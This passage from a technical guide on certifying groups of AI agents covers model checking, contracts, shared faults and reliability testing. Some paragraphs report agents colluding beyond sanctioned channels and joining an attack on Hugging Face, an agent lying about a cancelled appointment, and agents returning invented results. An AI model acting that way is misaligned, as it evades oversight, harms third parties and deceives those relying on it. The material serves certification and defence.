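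The property to check was that, after the announcements, a cryptographer who did not pay knows either that no cryptographer paid or that one of the others did, but not which one. Lomuscio and colleagues gave the same problem to two other model checkers for knowledge, MCTK and MCK, and stopped any run that reached 24 hours.

| Cryptographers | Yes/no variables in MCMAS | MCMAS | MCTK | MCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
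| 10 | 93 | 0.09 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 20 | 183 | 0.67 seconds | 35 seconds | 13 hours 19 minutes |
| 50 | 453 | 13 seconds | 72 seconds | Over 24 hours |
| 60 | 543 | 14 seconds | Over 24 hours | Over 24 hours |

Checking 60 agents in 14 seconds is impressive, but the cryptographers behave very regularly. In another puzzle, prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through its light switch. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been there. MCMAS used an ATL formula about what the prisoners can achieve together to confirm that a known solution works. With 25 prisoners, the model had only 196 variables, but checking it took between 1 hour 41 minutes and 2 hours 25 minutes.

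The order of the variables in the diagrams also affects how long a check takes. On a horse-racing puzzle with 40 horses, MCMAS took less than four minutes with one ordering and over 24 hours with another. A certifier therefore can't predict from the number of agents or variables whether a check will finish.

More practical systems have also been verified. Lomuscio and colleagues describe a contract for supplying software and hardware, in which the parties can change the design and must pay penalties for breaches. Their model of it has about a million reachable states. MCMAS verified in a few seconds that a client who keeps to the contract always knows that either the system is installed correctly or somebody else will owe a penalty. They had no difficulty with similar business models of up to 10¹² states, though the ten robots could have almost 100,000 times as many.

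MCMAS has an option that looks for deadlocks by searching for states with no next state. If the developer's model includes "wait" as an action, this option would miss the deadlock between the two robots at their entrances, because waiting leads back to the same state, which counts as a next state. The certifier should check a formula such as ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩F (inA ∨ inB), which requires that from every reachable state, the robots can eventually get one of them into the corridor.

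Like most model checkers, MCMAS also needs a separate model of the robots' code. Lomuscio and colleagues wrote some of their models by hand and used compilers to generate others. AJPF can avoid this step by running several BDI agents together, even ones written in different languages. But Dennis and colleagues conceded in 2011 that AJPF's performance was "still not high" for larger groups.

### Symmetry and abstraction

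If the robots are identical, it often doesn't matter which robot is in which state. Suppose the hospital buys more robots and replaces the give-way rule with a shared software lock that lets one robot at a time into the corridor. Each robot is away, waiting or crossing. With 20 robots, this system has 11,534,336 reachable joint states. But if the checker records only how many robots are waiting and whether one is crossing, it needs only 41 states. For ten robots with 50 local states each, counting the robots in each state reduces 9.8 × 10¹⁶ joint states to about 6.3 × 10¹⁰.

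This works only if swapping two robots makes no difference to the system or to the property. A rule that Robot A always goes first would break the symmetry, and so would a requirement about Robot A's deliveries alone.

Abstraction leaves out details that do not affect the property being checked. If battery level has no effect on who enters the corridor, the model can ignore it, which cuts each robot's 50 local states to 10 and the joint states of ten robots to 10¹⁰. The simplified model must still allow everything the real robots might do. As with AJPF's random inputs, a proof that the robots never meet in the corridor then covers the real robots too, but a counterexample may be a false alarm.

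ATL formulas need more care. To prove that Robot B can deliver whatever Robot A does, the simplified model must not give Robot B any option it lacks in reality, or take away any option from Robot A. Simplifying both robots in the same way could easily break one of these conditions.

### Proofs for any number of identical agents

A proof for a hospital's 20 robots doesn't cover the system once the hospital adds another robot. In parameterised verification, researchers look for a cutoff, which is a number of agents such that a proof for that many also covers any larger number.

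The lock system has a cutoff of two for the rule that no two robots are ever in the corridor together.

1. Suppose that in some larger group, two robots did end up in the corridor together.
2. Remove every other robot from that run. The two that remain can still take all the same steps, because removing robots can only leave the lock free more often.
3. The result is a run in which a group of just two robots breaks the rule.
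4. A model checker can search all eight reachable joint states of the two-robot system and find no such run. No larger group can therefore break the rule either.

A search of eight states thus covers the 11.5 million states of the 20-robot system, as well as every larger system. The argument requires that the robots run the same program, affect one another only through the lock, and never need another robot in order to take a step. If a robot could enter only after another robot at the far end confirmed that the way was clear, removing the second robot would make entry impossible and the argument would fail.

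The cutoff also depends on the property. Suppose the lock admits robots in order of arrival, no robot can join the queue twice, and each crossing takes four minutes. With two robots, neither waits more than four minutes, but with ten, the last in the queue may wait 36 minutes and miss the hospital's 30-minute limit for deliveries.

No method can find a cutoff for every system, and some systems have none, so the certifier should ask for proof that the claimed cutoff applies to the system and property being checked. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers MCMAS-P, a version of MCMAS for an unbounded number of agents, but labels it experimental. Groups whose members can join or leave during a run raise further problems, such as a robot leaving while it holds the lock.

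### Groups that contain neural networks

A neural network also determines what an agent does in each situation, so in principle a checker could include it in the joint model, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units and decisions. Many networks consist of units that either output zero or pass on their input, so each unit has two cases. A small network with 20 such units has up to 2²⁰ combinations of cases, about a million. If two robots each have one such network, a single joint decision has up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and ten decisions in a row have up to 2⁴⁰⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, so proofs may be feasible for small networks and short runs. Language models are far larger, and a proof about even one is out of reach.

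Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) write in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used formal verification of multi-agent systems to check whether language-model agents follow negotiation protocols. Their software checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other agent receives it, but it doesn't prove anything about all the states the agents could reach.

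The experiment had 30 trials per condition with each of two language models. When the agents bargained freely, they reached agreement about 97% of the time with one model and 93.3% with the other. A structured protocol raised both figures to 100%, but with so few trials that is only one or two more agreements per model. Checking the messages also made the outcomes less variable.

Their auction experiment used a type of auction in which, according to a standard theorem, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. When a single item is for sale, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. One model bid its true value in every trial, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close. The theorem correctly identifies the best strategy for both models, but only one followed it consistently. A certifier with a proof that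 cooperation is in every agent's interest would likewise need evidence that these particular agents cooperate.

For some safety rules, the certifier can leave the networks out of the proof, as with the small BDI agent that approved a single robot's requests. Here the lock does that job for both robots, whose wheels can take them into the corridor only with its permission. The model checker can let each robot request entry, wait, stop or leave whenever it likes, and then check:

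⟨⟨lock⟩⟩G ¬(inA ∧ inB)

Alur and colleagues call this type of property controllability. If the formula holds and the lock's program follows the winning strategy, the robots never meet in the corridor, whichever language models drive them. The proof assumes that the wheels respond correctly to the lock and that the lock can detect when a robot has left.

The lock cannot guarantee deliveries in the same way, because a robot might enter the corridor and stay there, but it can guarantee that the system calls a porter if a robot has been in the corridor for five minutes.

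## Putting separately certified agents together

A hospital might buy Robot A from one company and Robot B from another, each with its own certificate. The certifier would need details of both programs to model the robots together, as in the corridor proofs, and the companies may refuse to share those details. The two certificates can still support a claim about the pair, but only if each company states what its evidence assumes about the other robot and somebody checks that the other robot behaves that way.

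### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard method for combining such evidence. Engineers write a contract (A, G) for each agent, where A is an assumption about everything outside the agent, including the other agents, and G is a guarantee about the agent's own behaviour. An agent meets its contract if G holds in every run where A holds.

Suppose the robots take turns by radio. Each robot enters the corridor only after the other has sent it the message "the corridor is yours". The message is true if the corridor is empty at that moment and the sender then stays out until it gets the corridor back. Each company proves the same contract for its own robot:

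- Assumption: every message the other robot has sent so far was true.
- Guarantee: every message this robot sends is true.

Neither company needs the other's code. Robot A sends its message only after leaving the corridor, and then waits outside. Its message could be false only if Robot B were in the corridor, which Robot B's last message rules out if it is true.

The reasoning is sound even though each robot's guarantee depends on the other's, because each message depends only on earlier ones. Staff start the system with both robots outside the corridor and give Robot A the first turn. If any message were false, there would be a first false one. Every message before it would be true, so its sender's assumption would hold, and the sender's company has proved that the message is true whenever that assumption holds. This is a contradiction, so every message is true and the robots never meet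 in the corridor.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts for groups of learning agents, in which each agent may rely on all the others to meet their obligations. The obligations are limited to safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any run that breaks a safety property does so at some first moment, and the argument about the messages depends on this.

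### A circle that proves nothing

Suppose the companies prove something about deliveries instead. One proves that Robot A eventually crosses the corridor if Robot B eventually does, and the other proves the reverse. If both robots stand at their entrances forever, neither assumption holds, so both robots meet their contracts without delivering anything. The earlier argument does not apply, because there is no first moment at which a robot has failed to cross "eventually".

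A certifier can find this gap by calculation. Let a mean that Robot A eventually crosses and b mean that Robot B does. Robot A's contract has the assumption b and the guarantee b → a, and Robot B's has the assumption a and the guarantee a → b. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard rule for combining contracts:

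- The combined guarantee is that all the individual guarantees hold.
- The combined assumption is that all the individual assumptions hold, or at least one individual guarantee fails.

Here the combined guarantee is that both robots cross or neither does. The individual assumptions all hold if both cross, and a guarantee fails if exactly one does. The combined assumption covers both cases, so it is a ∨ b, meaning at least one robot crosses. The hospital now knows that if one robot crosses, both will, but nobody has shown that either will go first.

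A related operation, the quotient, calculates what is missing. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) proposes using it when a developer delegates part of a task to an agent. If the whole system needs the contract (A₁, G₁) and one agent already meets (A₂, G₂), the quotient is the least demanding contract that will do for the rest:

- Assumption: A₁ ∧ G₂
- Guarantee: (G₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(A₁ ∧ G₂)

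Suppose the hospital requires a ∧ b with no assumptions, and Robot A meets its contract above. The formula then requires Robot B to guarantee b, assuming only b → a, so Robot B has to cross without waiting for Robot A.

Deadlines can also make the circular argument valid. If each company proves that its robot hands the corridor back within five minutes of receiving it, each handover again depends only on earlier ones. A missed deadline happens at a definite moment, so the argument about the first failure applies.

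### How much splitting the proof saves

Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, extended the method to ATL, the logic of what a coalition can guarantee. They tested it on models of factory robots carrying packages to a storage area. The robots had to be able to keep all their batteries above zero until at least one package arrived. The researchers guessed that the first robot had enough energy to deliver a package alone, so they had to check only that it could do so and that each of the others could keep its own battery from running out.

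Splitting the model reduced the number of states from 8,170 to 1,356 in the smallest case, with two robots. With three robots and three locations, the model of the whole system ran out of memory, while the split version had about 440,000 states and took at most 58 seconds. With four robots, the split version ran out of time.

The rule they used is sound but cannot prove some true claims. In another of their examples, two trains that share a tunnel can ensure, by taking turns, that each keeps passing through it. But neither train can guarantee this for itself, because the other could block it, so the claim about the pair does not follow from any claims about the individual trains. Mikulski and colleagues give a second rule that treats subgroups as single units. It can prove every true claim, but only because the subgroup may be the whole coalition, which brings back the original problem. With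 robots working in pairs, verification using this rule finished for six robots but timed out for eight.

### When agents are less separate than their contracts assume

Contracts also usually assume that the agents affect one another only through known channels. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research later examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated with one another, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

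METR cautions that its data missed some of the activity and that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the rest. But no plausible correction to the counts would justify assuming that agents are isolated. A certifier therefore needs separate evidence that agents can't communicate outside the channels in their contracts, because without it, tests of each agent alone can't establish any limit on what the group can do.

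Most of the evidence about groups of agents is less formal than a contract. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and finds that the work on multi-agent systems relies mainly on benchmarks. It argues that component tests and a limited set of integration tests are not enough, because failures often arise from how planners, memory, tools, users and other agents interact.

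### Shared faults

Suppose a hospital has ten robots, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten work is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If they are copies that fail only because of a single shared fault, they all work or fail together, so the chance that all ten work is 99%.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| At least one robot fails | 9.6% | 1% |
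| All ten robots fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The copies fail on fewer days, but on those days the hospital has no working robots. A claim about the group therefore has to specify which kind of failure matters.

If the hospital needs all ten robots to work, it can add up their individual failure risks without assuming that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is at most 10%, close to the 9.6% it would be if the failures were independent.

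*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to the safety checks inside a single language-model agent. It proposes a user layer that checks the plan against instructions and policies, an operational layer that checks whether current conditions are within the certified ones, and a functional layer that limits a robot's movements as it acts. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, and the operational layer blocks the visit to one of them because it is closed for a clinical procedure.

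Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, and holds with some probability p. If all three guarantees must hold, the chance of safe behaviour is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, which is 97% when each p is 99%. A more precise figure is the probability that the first guarantee holds, times the probability that the second holds given the first, times the probability that the third holds given both. Neither calculation assumes independence. The proposal includes illustrative numbers but no experiments, and covers only single agents.

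Bensalem and colleagues observe that if failures tend to occur together, a calculation that assumes independence is too pessimistic. That is true when every part has to work, but the same calculation is too optimistic when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

Suppose three copies of a model vote on whether the corridor is clear, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time. If all their errors come from a shared fault, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time, so the two extra copies don't help. Even if only a tenth of each copy's errors come from a shared fault, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. The shared fault then causes about four-fifths of the wrong votes, and adding more copies would not remove it.

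Agreement between copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Using different language models helps somewhat, but Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models share much of their training data and that all the layers examine the same plan. They suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the robot's movements that shares no parameters with the language model. A bumper that stops the motors on contact is also a useful back-up, because a misleading prompt can't affect it.

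### Agents from different makers

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether honest agents could arrange a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its own user's calendar, and all had to agree on a time without breaking existing commitments. In some groups every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while in others one agent, usually the professor's, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the success rates over ten runs.

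| How the agents communicated | All GPT-5.4: 3 assistants, 5 assistants | Mixed: 3 assistants, 5 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, with a separate memory for each conversation | 50%, 30% | 0%, 0% |
| One-to-one, with one memory for all conversations | 70%, 50% | 100%, 90% |
| Group channel | 90%, 60% | 90%, 80% |

The mixed groups failed every time in the first row, and did better than the uniform groups in the second. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran the professor's agent, it was more likely to start by asking everyone for their availability, but it could not combine the answers when the agents had separate memories. GPT-5.4 was more likely to propose a time first, which worked if everyone was free. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, but a gap between 0% and 100% is unlikely to be chance. Certifying either model on its own would not have revealed this result, because it depended on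 how well the agents' strategies suited the way they communicated.

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", five layers of software that would manage identity, message delivery, limits on actions, rules for each kind of task, and enforcement. Companies could then certify their agents against the same rules. Certifiers can't rely only on an agent's own description of its abilities. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues point out in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) that A2A, a widely used standard for communication between agents, lets an agent advertise skills without proving it has them. A dishonest agent could accept a task it can't do and return invented results.

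### Members that join or leave

In every row of the table where any runs succeeded, the success rate fell as the group grew from three assistants to five. Evidence about a group of one size may therefore not apply after another assistant joins. Sifakis and Harel see two main problems for autonomous systems, which are designing the agents and validating systems in which the number of interacting agents changes.

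Suppose Robot C arrives from another ward during a shift. It was certified for a corridor where robots don't take turns, so it enters whenever its scanner shows nobody there. Robot A has the turn and enters from the other end, and they meet. A robot dropping out causes a different problem. If Robot B's battery dies while it has the turn, Robot A waits forever.

The best available way to handle a new agent is to compare contracts before admitting it. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* confirms that any agent that meets the first contract then also meets the second. The hospital could write one contract for the role of corridor robot and reject Robot C because Robot C's contract does not refine it.

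This check is enough only if the proof about the group covers the new number of members. The rule for combining contracts applies to a fixed list, so the certifier must repeat the calculation or use a proof that holds for any number of agents. To handle departures, the hospital could use a supervisor program that takes the turn back from a robot that has stopped sending messages, once a sensor confirms the corridor is empty.

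### Agents that reason about one another

Some agents predict what the others will do instead of following a fixed rule. Suppose a robot at depth 0 always waits at the entrance. A robot at depth 1 assumes the other robot is at depth 0 and will wait, so it enters. A robot at depth 2 assumes the other is at depth 1 and will enter, so it waits. The decision reverses with each further depth.

A depth-1 robot and a depth-2 robot therefore work well together, but two depth-1 robots meet in the corridor, and two depth-2 robots wait forever. If a company upgrades its robot from depth 1 to depth 2, a pair that worked may stop working, even though the upgraded robot reasons more deeply. Testing a robot with one partner is therefore weak evidence of how it will work with another.

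The number of nested beliefs also grows quickly as the chain of agents gets longer. With ten agents, there are 90 statements of the form "A believes that B believes the corridor is clear". There are 810 with three agents in the chain and 7,290 with four, if no agent appears twice in a row. A certifier could list these beliefs in a formal model, but a language-model agent has no separate record of them for the certifier to inspect.

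Real conversations add delays, which Chugh and colleagues illustrate with three agents, Alice, Bob and Cara. Alice proposes Tuesday, and Cara asks for Wednesday. Alice switches to Wednesday to suit Cara, just as Cara gives up and agrees to Tuesday. The group channel delivered messages to everyone in the same order, but agents could still start a reply before they had read the latest message.

The most practical remedy is to remove the need for agents to predict each other. A lock or a turn rule does this in the corridor. The auction rules described earlier also do it, because a bidder's best strategy does not depend on what the others do. However, outcomes alone don't show whether the agents follow that strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models, and with both, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 30 trials, even though one model rarely bid its true value.

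An agent can also manipulate another's beliefs, for example by giving it selected facts that lead it to a false conclusion. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their three layers do not cover this. They suggest a further layer that would trace each instruction from another agent back to a verified person, but leave its design to future work. This would block unauthorised instructions, but an authorised agent could still pass on a misleading selection of facts.

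### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Every agent can follow its own rules while the group breaks a rule for the whole system. In an experiment by Chugh and colleagues, an adversary had five students' agents each ask a professor's agent about a single weekday. Each request was reasonable on its own, but together the answers revealed the professor's calendar for the whole week. The attack succeeded in 30% of runs with one combination of models and 60% with the other.

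Actions that are each acceptable can together break a requirement, even without an adversary. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but the network then misses the required recovery time. In their medical example, an agent speeds up several hospital discharges, each justified, but together they break a rule about total observation time.

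They argue that developers should check the whole sequence of actions and its cumulative effect against the organisation's rules. For the calendar, this could mean a weekly limit on how many days the professor's agent reveals to all students combined. A limit per student would not help, because no student asked about more than one day. The combined limit would also turn away some honest students, so somebody has to decide how much inconvenience the protection is worth.

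Checking whole sequences is still mostly a research agenda. Lotfi and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and they say existing methods enforce rules on one agent at a time. Applying these methods to a group would require a monitor that can observe the relevant actions of every agent, including agents that belong to other organisations.

### Messages in ordinary language

A radio message from a fixed list has one meaning, which the makers can define in the contract, but language-model agents usually write to one another in ordinary sentences. In the scheduling experiments, two GPT-5.4 agents with separate memories exchanged an average of 162 messages per meeting. They sent most of these after booking the meeting, when they kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks.

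Albayaydh and Zhao check negotiation messages with a program that requires a fixed format. The program rejects a message that breaks a firm rule, such as an offer made after the deadline, and flags a message that looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one.

They scored each bargain by its total value to both agents, as a fraction of the best possible total. Checking the messages reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 0.152 to 0.083 with the smaller of two Llama models, and from 0.066 to 0.058 with the larger. The average score hardly changed, rising from 0.758 to 0.782 with the smaller model and falling from 0.835 to 0.828 with the larger, so there is little sign that the checks made the agents better negotiators. When three agents had to divide five tasks among themselves, they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials, although flaws in that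 experiment make the cause unclear.

A correctly formatted message can also be false. Chugh and colleagues had one agent tell another that a conflicting appointment had been cancelled. When both agents used GPT-5.4, the lie worked in every run. Some agents acted on the claim even after recognising that nobody had verified it. To prevent this, the contract needs a rule about who may announce a cancellation, and the receiving agent needs a way to check with that person or system.

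### Responsibility for a joint failure

Contracts help assign responsibility. Investigators can look for an agent that broke its guarantee while its assumption held, and question its maker first. But in the case of the two robots that never cross, both companies kept their promises and the hospital still got no deliveries. The fault lies in the combination, so it makes sense to hold whoever combined the robots responsible, and to name that party before the system goes into use.

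Investigators also need to know who asked for what. Suppose a pharmacy agent asks a delivery agent to fetch some medicine, and the delivery agent asks Robot B to unlock its drawer for a visitor. Lotfi and colleagues explain that under A2A, an agent can identify only its immediate caller. Robot B therefore can't tell whether the original request came from a nurse or from somebody who had taken control of the pharmacy agent. If the wrong person gets the medicine, investigators won't be able to tell from the robot's log either.

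Tools already exist to record who authorised each request. An internet standard for passing on access rights supports signed chains of delegation, in which each link shows who authorised the next, but it is optional in agent protocols. A hospital could require every supplier to use it, though the record would not show why a language model in the middle of the chain passed a request on.

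## Estimating how often the system fails

Some questions about an agent have numerical answers, such as how often Robot A's scanner misses a patient or how often a language model writes a dangerous plan. A certifier can estimate these numbers by planning tests as a statistical experiment, but can't get them from proofs.

1. Define a run and a failure. For Robot A, a run could be one delivery, and a failure could be any contact with a person or any blocked escape route.
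2. Draw the tests from the operating conditions in realistic proportions. If a tenth of deliveries happen at night, about a tenth of the tests should too.
3. Choose the confidence level, the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before starting.
4. Run the tests and count the failures.
5. Report an upper bound on the failure rate. A robot that completes 100 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of almost 3%.

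The third step stops testers from repeating the test until they get a good result. If they restart the count after every failure without changing the robot, even a bad robot will eventually produce a long series of successes.

### How many runs without a failure

Suppose the robot fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester chooses n so that a robot with a failure rate of p would pass at most 5% of the time:

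(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2.9957 ÷ 0.0010005, or 2,995 runs after rounding up. For 1 in a million, it gives about 3 million. At 40 deliveries a day, Robot A would need 75 days for the first claim and 205 years for the second.

The 95% means that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It doesn't mean that this robot has a 95% chance of being acceptable, because that chance also depends on how good the robot was likely to be before the test.

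A robot that fails once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, can still fail the test, because it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. If the test plan allows one failure, the tester needs about 4,740 runs, but this robot's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%.

High failure rates are easy to detect. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which none of 16 language-model agents scored above 60% for safety. An agent that fails 40% of its tests has a 0.6% chance of passing ten in a row.

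### Rates too low to test

Designers of civil aircraft often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit isn't too strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that barely met this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, before failing once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

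*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough to support a claim about them.

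A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about 46 days, but someone would have to allow the cars on the road before having the evidence meant to inform that decision.

As a shortcut, engineers have tried reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly the rate falls as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program that failed on about 1 input in 1,300 after six fixes. According to the model, the program would meet the aviation limit after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures usually appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

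Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the versions may share faults, as copies of a language model do. Butler and Finelli consider versions that are each wrong on one input in a million and receive one input per second. The chance of a wrong vote in an hour is about 1 in 93 million if the errors are independent, but could be as high as about 1% if they are not. Testers could find out which figure is closer by counting the errors that two versions make together, but these are too rare to observe if the system is as reliable as its designers hope. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

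Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation limit takes only about 16 days. Few systems that control moving machines meet these conditions.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. They cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants, under which designers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For Robot A, that could mean a low top speed as well as the bumper.

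### Sampling runs of a model

A computer can simulate thousands of deliveries that a hospital couldn't easily stage. In statistical model checking, a tester writes the requirement as a temporal logic formula, generates random runs of a model and uses software to check the formula on each run. The proportion of runs that satisfy the formula is an estimate of the probability that the system meets the requirement. Every simulated run has to end, so the requirement needs a deadline, such as "Robot A delivers its load within 30 minutes".

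Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an estimate within 0.01 at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) = 3.6889 ÷ 0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up

The size of the model doesn't appear in this formula, so the method works for groups of robots with far too many joint states to search. The simulation can include a real language model, because the tester only has to run it. But making the estimate ten times more precise takes 100 times as many runs. Estimating a probability to within 0.0001 would take about 184 million runs, so Hoeffding's bound is more useful for questions about punctuality than about rare collisions.

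Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability from a model that must contain every state and the probability of every transition. Suppose Robot A can use only the corridor, and time passes in five-minute steps. When the corridor is clear, the robot tries to cross and succeeds 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, a patient enters, and the robot backs out and finds the corridor blocked at the next step. A blocked corridor has a 50% chance of being clear one step later.

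Let C(k) be the robot's chance of delivering with k steps left if the corridor is clear, and B(k) its chance if the corridor is blocked. Both are zero when no steps are left. Otherwise:

- C(k) = 0.9 + 0.1 × B(k − 1)
- B(k) = 0.5 × C(k − 1) + 0.5 × B(k − 1)

| Steps left | Chance of delivering if the corridor is clear | Chance of delivering if it is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 45.0% |
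| 3 | 94.5% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 93.5% |

Thirty minutes is six steps. If the corridor is clear on 80% of the robot's arrivals, its chance of delivering on time is 0.8 × 98.9% + 0.2 × 93.5%, or 97.8%. Statistical model checking with 18,445 runs would probably give an estimate between 96.8% and 98.8%.

The exact answer is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If a blocked corridor clears 30% of the time at each step instead of 50%, the chance of delivering on time falls to 93.2%, and a robot that met a 95% requirement no longer does. A simulation with the same wrong figure would be wrong by the same amount. The certifier should therefore ask who measured each probability and repeat the calculation with less favourable values.

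Researchers have applied both approaches to groups of robots. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a study that used the probabilistic model checker PRISM on a swarm of foraging robots, and another that used random sampling to assess collision avoidance among a large and changing number of vehicles.

### Adding evidence from before the test

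The failure-free formula treats a carefully verified robot and an untested prototype alike. Bayesian methods instead start with a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate was before the test, and update it with the results.

Without prior evidence, updating on test results doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of failing in the next t hours. To have the same confidence in a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours. In another of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

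Earlier projects can justify some prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which a method that has succeeded n times out of n has an expected (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of succeeding next time. If a company built eight earlier robots in the same way and all met their target, the ninth has a 90% chance of meeting its own. They consider this optimistic because a new product is rarely similar enough to the old ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence can also come from conventional verification of a simple safety subsystem. For Robot A, that could be a proof about the small agent that approves each entry to the corridor.

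Such evidence rarely justifies a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors often fill the gaps with a mathematically convenient curve, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the conclusion can depend heavily on that choice when the data contain few or no failures. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result.

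Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that Robot A fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. If the robot completes n runs without a failure, the most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the rest just above 1 in 1,000. The resulting confidence is:

θ × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ [θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ]

| Prior confidence (θ) | Failure-free runs needed | Real confidence after 830 runs |
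|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 95% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 68% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 19% |

A well-supported prior of 90% thus reduces the test from 2,995 runs to 830. The last column shows the danger of a wrong prior. If the assessor claims 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, the report will state 95% confidence after 830 runs, but the correct figure is 68%. The test results would not reveal the mistake, since all 830 runs succeeded. The certifier therefore has to examine the evidence for the prior as carefully as the tests.

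*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could make the required amount of testing feasible for cars. Language-model agents are a harder case, because nobody can prove much about what they will choose, and success with one model is weak evidence about the next.

### Runs that depend on one another

All the test sizes above assume independent runs. Suppose a tester runs Robot A in batches of ten, and that day's lighting determines whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. The 2,995 runs are then equivalent to about 300 independent ones, which support a claimed failure rate of only 1 in 100.

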